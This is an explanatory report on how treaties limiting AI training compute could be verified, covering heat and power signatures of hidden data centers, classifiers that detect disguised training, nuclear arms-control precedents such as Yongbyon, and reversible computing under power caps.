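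Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the site's hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Getting that close would usually mean entering the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

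### Why the building work shows more than the heat

Building an underwater site is easier to detect than its heat. The site's capsules resemble submarine hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Satellites can monitor the shipyards. The site would also need a submarine power cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships can lay one large enough. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find any that stop.

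Ships would return to the site for maintenance. While training Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians don't have to touch the hardware each time, but common repairs include unplugging a network connector and cleaning an optical fiber. The operator of a seabed cluster would have to raise a capsule for such repairs, or install enough spare chips and connections that failures hardly mattered.

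Teague and colleagues therefore expect outsiders to detect such a site, if at all, during construction or repair. A cable laid before an agreement took effect, or one that looked like part of a normal commercial project, might go unnoticed. They consider underwater sites possible for a determined state but much less likely than sites underground or inside ordinary industrial buildings, where technicians can reach the machines and construction attracts less notice.

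### Underground and industrial sites

Teague and colleagues reach that judgment without calculating the heat of an underground site, but rock absorbs heat slowly. If the walls of a tunnel were 20 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, each square meter would absorb about 10 watts on average over the first year, and less after that. A 100 MW data center would need about ten square kilometers of tunnel wall to absorb its heat. In practice it has to send its heat to the surface in air or water, in the same quantities as a data center above ground. Analysts can look for the outlet even though they can't see the data center.

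Seismometers might also help, because they can record the vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site, because the instrument has to be close to it.

The heat from a data center inside a factory is visible but hard to tell apart from the factory's own. Thermal satellites pick up all kinds of hot industrial equipment. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu hopes to use the same type of images to monitor blast furnaces, cement kilns and gas flares. Near such sources, even a large data center adds little to the total heat. A 1,000 MW gas plant that turns 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off about 1,860 MW of heat, so a 100 MW data center next door would add only about 5 percent. An analyst would have to look at individual coolers, or compare the factory's electricity and fuel use with the amount of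 metal or cement it sells.

Reusing the heat causes a milder version of the problem. If a 10 MW data center heats 5,000 homes, each home receives two kilowatts, and an inspector could not use thermal images to trace that heat to a computer. The inspector can still measure the heat in the pipe that leaves the site. The operator probably measures it already, because customers pay for it by the kilowatt-hour. Homes need little heating in summer, so the site will normally have its own outdoor coolers as well.

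### Many small sites

A developer can spread its chips across several sites. In distributed training, several data centers each train a copy of the same model on different data and exchange their results over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, the power used by 5,500 American homes, which is below the 10 MW detection floor.

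Splitting up the chips slows training because the sites have to wait for one another's data. Scher and Thiergart suppose for the sake of argument that this adds 30 percent to the cost, which a government could easily afford. When they wrote, most evidence for training across separate sites came from small academic experiments, though Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers. The 20 sites together give off at least as much heat as a single big one, but no individual site stands out.

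The small sites also don't have to be secret to go uncounted. Epoch AI says the many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant share of AI computing, 404 Media reports. Epoch AI also says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who is using it.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than depend on finding data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. More than 80 percent of the power that data centers used at the time went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data center would mostly mean inspecting ones not used for AI.

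### In orbit

A data center in orbit has no air or water around it, so all its heat must leave as infrared radiation. An ideal radiator at 60 °C emits about 700 watts per square meter from each side. Shedding 100 MW would take about seven hectares of radiator panels, even if both sides faced cold space and absorbed no sunlight. The solar panels to power the computers would cover several times that area. Telescopes and radar could hardly miss a structure that large, and dividing it among a thousand satellites wouldn't hide it, because observers could track the individual satellites.

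Infrared measurements from a distance should work better for computers in orbit than for those on the ground, because no wind or evaporation carries heat away unseen. But a solar-powered satellite emits the same total infrared whether or not its computers are running. Its solar panels turn perhaps a quarter of the sunlight they absorb into electricity. If the computers are on, that energy becomes heat and leaves through the satellite's radiators; otherwise it stays in the solar panels as heat and radiates from there. To tell the difference, an observer needs an image sharp enough to separate the radiators from the solar panels, or a spectrum that shows their different temperatures.

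### What are the chips computing?

The amount of heat a computer gives off doesn't show what it is doing. A 75 MW cryptocurrency mine and a 75 MW AI site give off the same heat, even though the mine's specialized chips are useless for AI. The formula's upper limit for the mine would reach 10^26 operations within days or weeks, even though the mine performed no AI operations. Heat also can't show whether AI chips are training a new model or running an existing one for users (inference). Many proposed rules would restrict only training.

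Rapid changes in a chip's electricity use are more informative. In each training step, the chip runs data through the model, works backward through the calculations to determine how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and updates those numbers. The update mainly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power drops briefly. Inference only runs data through the model, so it doesn't have this dip.

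The dips are visible in the electric current but not in the heat that leaves the building. A cooling loop that removes 10 MW moves about 240 kilograms of water a second. If it holds 24 metric tons, the water takes 100 seconds to go around, and changes that last a second or so average out. To tell training from inference, inspectors therefore need electrical sensors inside the site or readings from the chips.

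### Tests against a cheating operator

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide. They recorded nine values, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific calculations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier that learned from these examples correctly separated training from everything else 98.2 percent of the time.

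They then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds and improved it in response. The attempts fell into 20 groups, some of which imitated mining or inference. To test the classifier on unfamiliar tricks, they trained it with one group left out at a time and then tested it on that group. Its average accuracy was 92.2 percent, but in five groups it detected fewer than 90 percent of cases, and in the hardest one only about 43 percent.

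False alarms would be a burden on a large site. The classifier mislabeled 3.06 percent of permitted work as training. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips and no training would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any time. Inspectors could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more training.

A bigger weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip's hardware prevents anyone from changing or replacing the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. The sensor took ten million readings a second. Their classifier needed five seconds of data to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy,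 even for AI models it hadn't been trained on.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. After learning from any three, the classifier caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth was a method that adjusts a small add-on to an existing model between stretches of inference. It caught that one 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the update raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

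Adjusting an add-on, the method that was hardest to detect, changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. A developer can adapt an existing model this way but would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch. A treaty that forbids only very large training runs could therefore probably tolerate some missed cases, but a treaty that also restricts improvements to existing models could not.

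Kimpson took the opposite approach. Inspectors first record the current the chip draws during its declared work, and the detector flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need examples of cheating. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second intervals that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training mixed into inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

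The method depends on a first recording that contains only permitted work. If some training is running while the inspectors record, the detector treats it as normal. In one test, training made up only about 5 percent of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, yet the detector missed every interval of the hidden run that was most similar to permitted work. It also raised no extra alarms to warn the inspectors. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run known training on the chip to check that the detector responds. This known training has to resemble permitted work closely, because even with the contaminated recording, the detector still caught ordinary training nearly every time.

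An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, such as large matrix multiplications. An operator who serves many models would have to declare each type of work. Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and didn't adapt the disguises to the detector, as a government's engineers surely would.

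In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work by its power use if a state was trying to cheat. Newer results are better than they expected, at least for one chip with a sensor on its cable, but may not hold for other equipment and software. When Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings, one wrongly labeled as training all the intervals in which the model was processing users' prompts, and the other completely failed to detect one of the hidden training runs.

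A sensor on every chip would also be expensive, so inspectors would prefer to use the meter for the whole building. Chips that train a model together go through each step at the same time, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector that finds this rhythm in power readings and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. Kimpson reports that it found training hidden among declared inference in simulated readings. The simulation includes smaller training jobs in the background, and the study also considers other loads that imitate the rhythm and what an operator would have to give up to suppress it. A test with a real data center's meter would show whether batteries, cooling equipment and thousands of unrelated jobs mask the rhythm.

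## Has heat served as evidence in arms control?

Yes. Analysts still use heat to tell whether North Korea's reactors are running, and inspectors can calculate from a reactor's heat how much plutonium it could have made. Heat was also good evidence of uranium enrichment while countries enriched by gaseous diffusion. Most of that heat signal disappeared when they switched to gas centrifuges, which do the same work with roughly a tenth of the electricity.

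### From heat to plutonium

When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits in a reactor, it releases about 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, nearly all of which becomes heat. It also releases 2.4 neutrons on average, one of which has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. Nuclei of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorb some of the others and turn into plutonium over the next few days.

A reactor that runs at one megawatt for a day gives off 8.64 × 10^10 joules, so about 2.7 × 10^21 nuclei must have split. If each fission led to one atom of plutonium, the day's output would be 1.07 grams. Real reactors lose some neutrons to the coolant and the structure, so the usual rule of thumb is a little under one gram per megawatt-day.

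Published figures roughly agree with this rule. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) write in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* that a 30 MW reactor could make one "significant quantity" of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses that term for roughly the amount a country needs for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. That is 0.73 grams per megawatt-day if the reactor never stops, and 0.91 if it runs 80 percent of the time. Two Soviet reactors at Seversk, with 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat, made an estimated 10 and 14 metric tons of plutonium in a little over three decades each. At continuous full power, that would be 0.71 and 0.65 grams per megawatt-day. The Soviet figures are a weak check because researchers may well have calculated the tonnages from the reactors' power.

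Heat limits a reactor's plutonium output much more tightly than it limits a chip's computing, because each fission leaves at most 1.4 neutrons after sustaining the chain reaction. A reactor of this kind could therefore never make more than about 1.5 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, and an inspector who assumed a perfect reactor would overestimate the plutonium by less than a factor of two. For chips, the estimated ceiling on 8-bit efficiency is about 150 times what Nvidia's Rubin achieves.

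Heat sets only an upper limit on plutonium production, as it does on computing. Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals received cooling water from the Soviet production reactors at Ozersk, and a 1987 Landsat image shows a plume up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In 1993 the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer than the rest of the lake, although all five plutonium reactors had reportedly shut down by the end of 1990. Zhang and von Hippel presume that the heat came from reactors making tritium, a different weapons material.

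### What satellites could detect in 2000

Zhang, then at Harvard, and von Hippel, at Princeton, wanted to know whether commercial satellites could confirm that countries had stopped producing material for weapons. Three satellites carried suitable thermal sensors. Landsat-5 had 120-meter pixels and Landsat-7 had 60-meter ones, and both could distinguish temperatures 0.5 to 1 °C apart. ASTER had 90-meter pixels but could detect a difference of 0.2 °C. Ordinary photographs could come from the new Ikonos satellite, which had one-meter pixels, and from the declassified archive of Corona, an American spy satellite program.

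| Site | Power, MW | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River reactors C and L, US | over 2,500 each | warm water, thermal image from an aircraft | 4 km streams at least 5 °C warmer than the river |
| Two Seversk reactors, Russia | 1,200 and 1,900 | vapor, Corona photograph | clearly visible |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant, US | about 1,000 | warm roofs, Landsat-5 | visible |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | 86 at full capacity | warm roof, Landsat-5 | not visible, but possibly shut down |
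| Khushab reactor, Pakistan | 40 to 70 | vapor, Ikonos photograph | barely visible |
| Dimona reactor, Israel | about 70 | vapor | probably too little in desert air |
| Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan | 0.1 to 0.5 | warm roof | too small for any of the three satellites |

The most useful sign of heat was often the white plume above a wet cooling tower, which is visible in an ordinary photograph. Air leaves the tower saturated with water, which condenses as the air cools. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that on a 20 °C day with 80 percent humidity, the plume from a Seversk tower would stretch 50 to 500 meters, depending on turbulence. An operator could get rid of the plume by mixing dry air into the tower, but in most climates that would greatly reduce its cooling capacity.

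Warm water is easier to hide in a big river. A reactor that gives off a gigawatt of heat can discharge 16 cubic meters of water a second, 15 °C warmer than the river. Diluting that flow 75-fold, to 1,200 cubic meters a second, reduces the warming to 0.2 °C, the smallest difference ASTER could detect. The Yenisei in Siberia carries thousands of cubic meters a second, so a long perforated pipe on its bed might have hidden the heat from the three underground reactors near Krasnoyarsk, which together produced up to 6 gigawatts. A 30 MW reactor would need only 36 cubic meters a second, which many rivers carry.

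Diffusion plants were the best thermal targets because they were enormous and hot inside. The three main buildings at Portsmouth, Ohio, each cover more than 11 hectares, and the uranium gas has to stay above about 70 °C to avoid solidifying. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) analyzed two Landsat-5 images of the Portsmouth plant. The roofs were 18 to 22 °C warmer than the average of the surrounding scene on a calm day in March 1994, and 11 to 12 °C warmer on a windy day in February 1991.

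Bernstein also tried to detect a partial shutdown. By 1994 the operator had switched off 85 to 90 percent of the stages in one building, and its roof had cooled by about 4 °C relative to a building still running. But the image supplier's pixel smoothing could have caused half of that difference, and uneven wind might account for more, so he drew no firm conclusion. He also had no image of the plant fully shut down, and he acknowledged the sun alone would make an empty building look warmer than the ground. He recommended using thermal images to trigger inspections or make them less frequent, but not to replace them.

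### Yongbyon

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so outsiders rely heavily on satellites to monitor the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Its older reactor, called the 5 MWe reactor after its planned electrical output, makes plutonium for weapons and gives off perhaps 20 to 25 MW of heat. A newer light-water reactor stands nearby.

Warm water in the Kuryong River has been the most dependable sign that North Korea's reactors at Yongbyon are running. In early 2022, Landsat images showed a semicircle of open water around the older reactor's discharge pipe while the rest of the river was frozen, according to *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* by Beyond Parallel, a research project at a Washington think tank. In December 2023, the IAEA (2023) reported that water from the newer reactor had become warm, which indicated that the reactor had started a chain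 reaction.

Heat from the reactor buildings has been less reliable. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* compared 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other reports of what was running. In eight months, the images showed strong heat at the reactors or in the river. In seven others the heat was weak even though at least one reactor was operating. In February 2023 the images showed none, although a photograph taken three days earlier showed water flowing from the discharge pipe. The study found no case of strong heat while the reactors were off, but it discusses only three interruptions, so a few more might have produced a false alarm.

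At the site's centrifuge plant, Beyond Parallel found strong heat in 12 months and weak or no heat in 14, although UN experts judged that the plant had run continuously for most of the period. All eight images from December, January and February showed weak or no heat. Heat from inside a building should stand out most in winter, so the strong readings in other months may have come largely from sunlight on the plant's dark roofs.

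Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, warns that thermal images can mislead. He compared Landsat thermal images of two Yongbyon plants with one of a walled triangle of sand at a naval base near San Diego. The sand looked much like the plants, with a hot center that cooled toward the edges. The sun had heated the sand, and the software that smooths Landsat's coarse pixels had probably created the hot center.

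North Korea may also have learned to hide the heat. It resealed or replaced the older reactor's roof and painted its walls between April and August 2025, while the reactor kept running, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025). Since then the building has shown no excess heat. In Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the satellite analyst Bruce Songhak Chung reports that the building's surface was −5 to −6 °C on December 21, 2025, colder than the river. He suspects new insulation but can't tell whether it was meant to save energy or to hide heat from satellites.

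The comparison with the river is not very informative, because flowing water can't be much colder than 0 °C and the building was about as cold as the air. The new surface may also emit less infrared than the old one. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a 1.3 percent difference in how well two surfaces emit infrared would look like a 1 °C difference in temperature. Whatever the reason, the renovation hid only the building's heat. A photograph from December 5, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025), shows hot water leaving the reactor's cooling system and steam rising from the turbine building.

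### Measuring a reactor's power on site

Inspectors with access to a research reactor can measure its heat directly with a thermohydraulic power monitor, which calculates power from the flow and temperature rise of the cooling water. An inspector could do the same at a data center's cooling pipes. Adding up the reactor's power over months gives its total energy in megawatt-days, which inspectors can use to calculate the most plutonium it could have made.

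Small measurement errors matter less at a reactor than at a data center. If the monitor on a 40 MW reactor read 5 percent low, the operator could hide 2 MW, enough to make about 1.8 grams of plutonium a day, but accumulating a significant quantity would take 12 years. Two megawatts of Rubin chips could do the arithmetic for a frontier training run in about eight months.

Reactors also give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, explain that inspectors can use them to confirm, with a nearby detector, that a reactor is running and at what power. The detectors are complex and expensive, so inspectors usually prefer simpler methods. Still, an operator can't insulate a building against antineutrinos or dilute them in a river, and a computer has no comparable emission.

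### Diffusion gives way to centrifuges

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with uranium-235 are lighter, so they pass through slightly more often. One barrier hardly changes the mixture, so Portsmouth had about 4,000 stages in a row. Compressing the gas turned more than 90 percent of the electricity into heat. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. This separates the two kinds far better in one step than a barrier does, so most of the repeated compression is unnecessary.

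Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Zhang and von Hippel give 2,300 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 100 to 300 for centrifuges, so a centrifuge plant uses between 3 and 13 percent as much energy for the same enrichment. Bernstein also puts the energy difference at about a factor of ten, and says a centrifuge plant's roof area is smaller by about the same factor.

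A significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, 25 kilograms, takes about 5,200 separative work units to produce. Making that much in a year would take an average of 1.5 megawatts by gaseous diffusion but only 60 to 180 kilowatts with centrifuges, about as much as one or two racks of AI chips use. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that the centrifuges at Kahuta would fit into 650 to 1,100 square meters, at most a tenth of a Landsat-5 thermal pixel. A Landsat-5 image from July 1992 showed no convincing heat even from the much larger centrifuge plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, most likely because their roofs were too cool.

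Operators may also be able to avoid detection by starting and stopping a small centrifuge plant between two satellite passes. A diffusion plant making weapon-grade uranium takes two or three months to reach steady operation, so a satellite has many chances to detect it.

### How outsiders found the centrifuges

People have been a better source of evidence than heat. According to Pabian, a dissident group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran began providing significant tip-offs about secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002.

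In North Korea, analysts recognized a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon by its shape. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* describes a central hall about 95 meters long and 24 wide, already under construction in April 2025, and the IAEA had noted its resemblance to a known plant at Kangson. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) reports that the building had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units by April 2026. In June, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among the centrifuges, and the IAEA matched them to satellite images of the construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The cooling equipment helped identify the plant because it was visible in images, not because anyone measured its heat. Epoch AI uses cooling equipment in a similar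 way when it counts fans.

Identifying buildings by shape can produce errors, such as the suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that Pabian describes, which turned out to be a cotton mill. Knowing what a building is also doesn't reveal what it makes. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reported more heat at the site's older centrifuge plant but did not establish whether it came from enrichment or maintenance, or whether any uranium produced was suitable for weapons. An observer of a warm data center has the same difficulty telling training from inference.

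### How computing compares

In arms control, remote measurements of heat have mostly served to show whether a plant is running. Glaser and Niemeyer point out that it is much easier to verify that a plant has shut down than how much it processes. Heat could therefore be used in a similar way to check an agreement to switch off large AI data centers. Limits on the amount of computing are harder to check, because inspectors would also need to know how much heat each operation produces.

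The table shows the power each kind of work needs if the work is spread over a year. The computing rows assume 8-bit operations and chips that average a third of their peak speed.

| One year's work | Average power, MW |
|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium | 30 (heat) |
| 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, by diffusion | 1.5 |
| 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, by centrifuge | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| 10^26 operations at the Abilene site's efficiency | 3.9 (IT power) |
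| 10^26 operations at Nvidia's Rubin site | 1.4 (with cooling) |
| 10^26 operations at the estimated limit for ordinary chips | 0.008 (chips only) |

The plutonium figure can hardly change, because it depends on the energy and neutrons of each fission. Computing is more like enrichment, where the result depends on the machine, but computing technology changes faster. About 31 years passed between the start of the Oak Ridge diffusion plant in 1945 and the opening of the Almelo demonstration plant in 1976, and several diffusion plants were still running in 2000. At 40 percent a year, chips become ten times as efficient in about seven years. An inspector could rely on the old heat signature of enrichment for decades, but would have to revise the signature of computing with every generation of chips.

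The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stayed about the same, so better enrichment machines made the plants smaller. AI developers have instead used more efficient chips to do more computing, and their largest sites give off more heat every year. Heat should therefore remain useful for finding the largest AI projects. It would be less useful for enforcing a treaty that forbids a fixed amount of computing, because more efficient chips could do that amount with less heat, just as centrifuges did for uranium enrichment.

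Enrichment plants also take in and send out material that inspectors can weigh. Glaser and Niemeyer consider a plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year, which should ship about four cylinders of reactor-grade uranium every two weeks. If the operator secretly made one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, about 60 percent of a cylinder would be missing from the expected output. Computing uses up no such material. The closest equivalent is counting chips, which shows how much computing an operator could do but not how much it has done.

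## Could reversible computing deliver more computing for the same heat?

Reversible computing could in principle deliver more computing for the same heat, with no known limit to the gain. The best test chip so far used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional circuit on a small task. Larger savings would mean running chips slowly and using many more of them to make up for the lost speed. A power cap would still limit how much computing the owner could do, but less than it does with ordinary chips.

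### Computing without erasing anything

According to Quanta Magazine, Landauer wondered whether a machine could avoid the heat of erasure by never deleting anything, but he dropped the idea because the machine's records would soon fill its memory. Bennett's 1973 method solves this problem. The machine keeps every intermediate result as it computes, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backward, which turns the intermediate results back into zeros.

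This works only if the machine can undo each step. The Toffoli gate acts on three bits and flips the third if the other two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so the gate can undo its own step. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. With some of its inputs fixed, the gate can also copy a bit or perform NOT, so a circuit of Toffoli gates can compute anything an ordinary chip can.

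Suppose a circuit has to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. It has two working bits, w1 and w2, and a blank bit for the answer. If all three inputs are 1, this is what happens:

| Step | w1 | w2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip w1 if a and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip w2 if w1 and c are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy: flip the answer if w2 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo: flip w2 if w1 and c are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
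| Undo: flip w1 if a and b are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This circuit uses five Toffoli gates, where an ordinary chip would need two AND gates. It returns the working bits to zero without erasing them, whatever the inputs were, and it preserves the inputs. If the inputs are no longer needed, the machine must erase them and give off heat, but the amount of heat depends on the number of inputs, not on the number of steps in the computation.

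The 1973 method roughly doubles the number of steps, and it needs room for every intermediate result, which is a bigger problem in a long computation. Bennett's 1989 paper showed how to use far less memory. A computation might be divided into 1,024 segments, for example. The machine can save a checkpoint, a copy of its working memory, at the end of any segment, but it can only clear that checkpoint by going back to the previous one and running the segment in reverse. Computer scientists treat this as a game with pebbles on a row of squares, where a player may add or remove a pebble only if the square before it has one.

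Bennett's trick is to compute the first half of a stretch, then the second half, and then undo the first half. The machine treats each half in the same way, and each quarter, down to single segments. Doubling the length of the computation then triples the work but adds only one checkpoint. Dividing each stretch into k parts instead of two takes (2k − 1)^n runs for k^n segments, with n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For 1,024 segments that gives a range of choices:

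| Method | Checkpoints | Segment runs | Work compared with an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (1973) | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 times |
| 32 parts, two levels | 63 | 3,969 | 4 times |
| 4 parts, five levels | 16 | 16,807 | 16 times |
| Halves, ten levels | 11 | 59,049 | 58 times |

A program that takes T steps can run reversibly in about T^(1+ε) steps, for any ε above zero, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of T. The 1989 result mainly saves memory and takes more time, although Quanta Magazine describes it as saving time in exchange for slightly more memory. Ming Li, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi later proved that no strategy can win the pebble game with fewer pebbles than the halving method. Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp showed that a reversible machine can run with practically no extra memory, but it may then take exponentially long.

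The extra steps also give off heat. A reversible method that takes four times as many steps saves energy only if each step gives off less than a quarter as much heat as an ordinary one.

AI should be one of the easier workloads to run reversibly. Most of its arithmetic adds products to running totals, and a machine that still holds a and b can undo t + ab by subtracting ab. Rounding would prevent this by discarding digits, so the machine would have to keep those digits or calculate with exact integers. In *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path* (2022), Michael Frank argues that such simple, repetitive arithmetic would also make a reversible AI accelerator much easier to design than a general-purpose processor. Frank has worked on reversible chips since the 1990s and is now at Vaire Computing, a London startup that hopes to sell them.

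### Why gradual charging wastes less

Logic that erases nothing saves little energy if the circuits waste it in other ways. To store a 1, an ordinary chip charges a small capacitance C abruptly, by connecting it to a supply at the full voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. Half of that is stored in the circuit, and the other half, ½CV², turns into heat in the transistor and the wire, whatever their resistance. The stored half becomes heat later, when the bit goes back to 0.

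In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time T, and the circuit's voltage follows closely behind. The charge CV flows as a steady current CV/T through the resistance R, so

heat = current² × resistance × time = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

RC is roughly the time the circuit takes to charge when the full voltage is applied at once. If the supply voltage instead ramps up over 20 times as long, the heat is a tenth of the usual ½CV². When the voltage ramps back down, most of the stored energy returns to the supply.

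Doubling T, the time each operation takes, halves the heat a reversible chip produces per operation. The chip also performs half as many operations a second, so its power falls to a quarter. An ordinary chip run at half speed and the same voltage uses half the power, because each operation still uses the same energy.

Gradual charging works only if the logic is reversible too. To recover charge gradually, the supply must start at the same voltage as the circuit, so the chip needs a record of whether the bit is 0 or 1. If it has already discarded that record, the charge drains away abruptly. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates about CV² of energy, not just the Landauer limit. This makes reversible logic useful long before chips approach that limit, which each switch in an H100 exceeds by a factor of 17,000 to 50,000.

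Slowing down stops helping at some point. Thornton gives the heat per cycle of a real circuit as

E(T) = (RC/T) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × T

The fixed losses come from small voltage jumps that the design fails to avoid. Leakage continues for as long as the cycle lasts, so a very slow chip leaks more energy per operation than it saves. The best ramp makes the first and last terms equal. Their sum is then proportional to the square root of the leakage, so engineers must cut leakage a hundredfold to cut this part of the heat tenfold. Frank reports the same rule. His group at Sandia National Laboratories simulated adiabatic circuits for an older 180-nanometer process, and the circuits wasted the least energy at 230 kilohertz, about 8,000 times slower than an H100's clock.

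The energy also has to go somewhere between cycles. Most designs use a resonator, a circuit that passes energy back and forth between a capacitance and an inductor (often a coil), much as a pendulum swaps height for speed. Zettaflops (2022), a small computing company in Albuquerque, points out that the overall saving depends on two shares multiplied together: the share of the energy that the logic returns, and the share of this that the supply can send back. The gain in operations per joule is

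1 / (1 − logic share × supply share)

If both shares are 90 percent, 81 percent of the energy comes back, allowing about five times as much computing for the same heat. With a perfect supply, it would be ten times as much.

The power supply is harder to build than the logic. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (DeBenedictis, 2025) estimates that the logic alone can return about 90 percent of its energy at a gigahertz, and 99 percent or more at lower speeds. But the chip still needs as much energy in each cycle as an ordinary one, and the resonator has to supply that energy and take it back. Frank's team designed a resonator for the 230-kilohertz circuits and hoped it would lose no more than 10 percent of the energy stored in the load per cycle, but as of early 2022 they had not confirmed that it could achieve this.

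### More chips under the same cap

Suppose a site has N reversible chips, each using a power p at full speed, and runs them all at a fraction s of that speed. Its total power P and its computing, measured in chips' worth of full-speed work, are

P = N × p × s²

computing = N × s = √(N × P / p)

Under a fixed power cap, total computing grows as the square root of the number of chips. An owner with four times as many chips can run each at half speed and get twice the computing for the same heat, but getting ten times the computing takes a hundred times as many chips.

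Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips. If a reversible version of the Rubin chip recovered 90 percent of its energy at full speed, the site could run 400,000 of them and do ten times the computing, leaving aside everything else that uses power. To do a hundred times the original computing, the site would have to run the reversible chips at a tenth of their full speed. Each would then draw a thousandth of a Rubin's power, and the site would need 40 million of them, about twice the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

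So an owner could do more computing under a power cap by adding chips, but each further gain would require buying more chips than the last. An authority could prevent most of this increase by also limiting the number of chips, since no chip can exceed its top speed.

In Epoch AI's example site, the AI chips use about 41 MW and the rest of the computing equipment uses 31 MW. If that 31 MW grows in step with the computing, reversible AI chips that recovered 90 percent of their energy would only about double the site's computing on the same power. Chips that gave off no heat would multiply it by 2.3. Any further gain would also require more efficient memory, networks and ordinary processors.

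The same square root appears in theories of how big computers can get. Heat leaves a machine through its surface, so the surface area limits how much computing an ordinary machine can do, however thick it is. In 1997 Frank and Thomas Knight showed that a reversible machine with surface area A and thickness d can do an amount of computing proportional to A√d. Making it 100 times as thick would allow ten times the computing with the same heat per square meter of surface. They assumed negligible leakage and no extra steps for reversibility.

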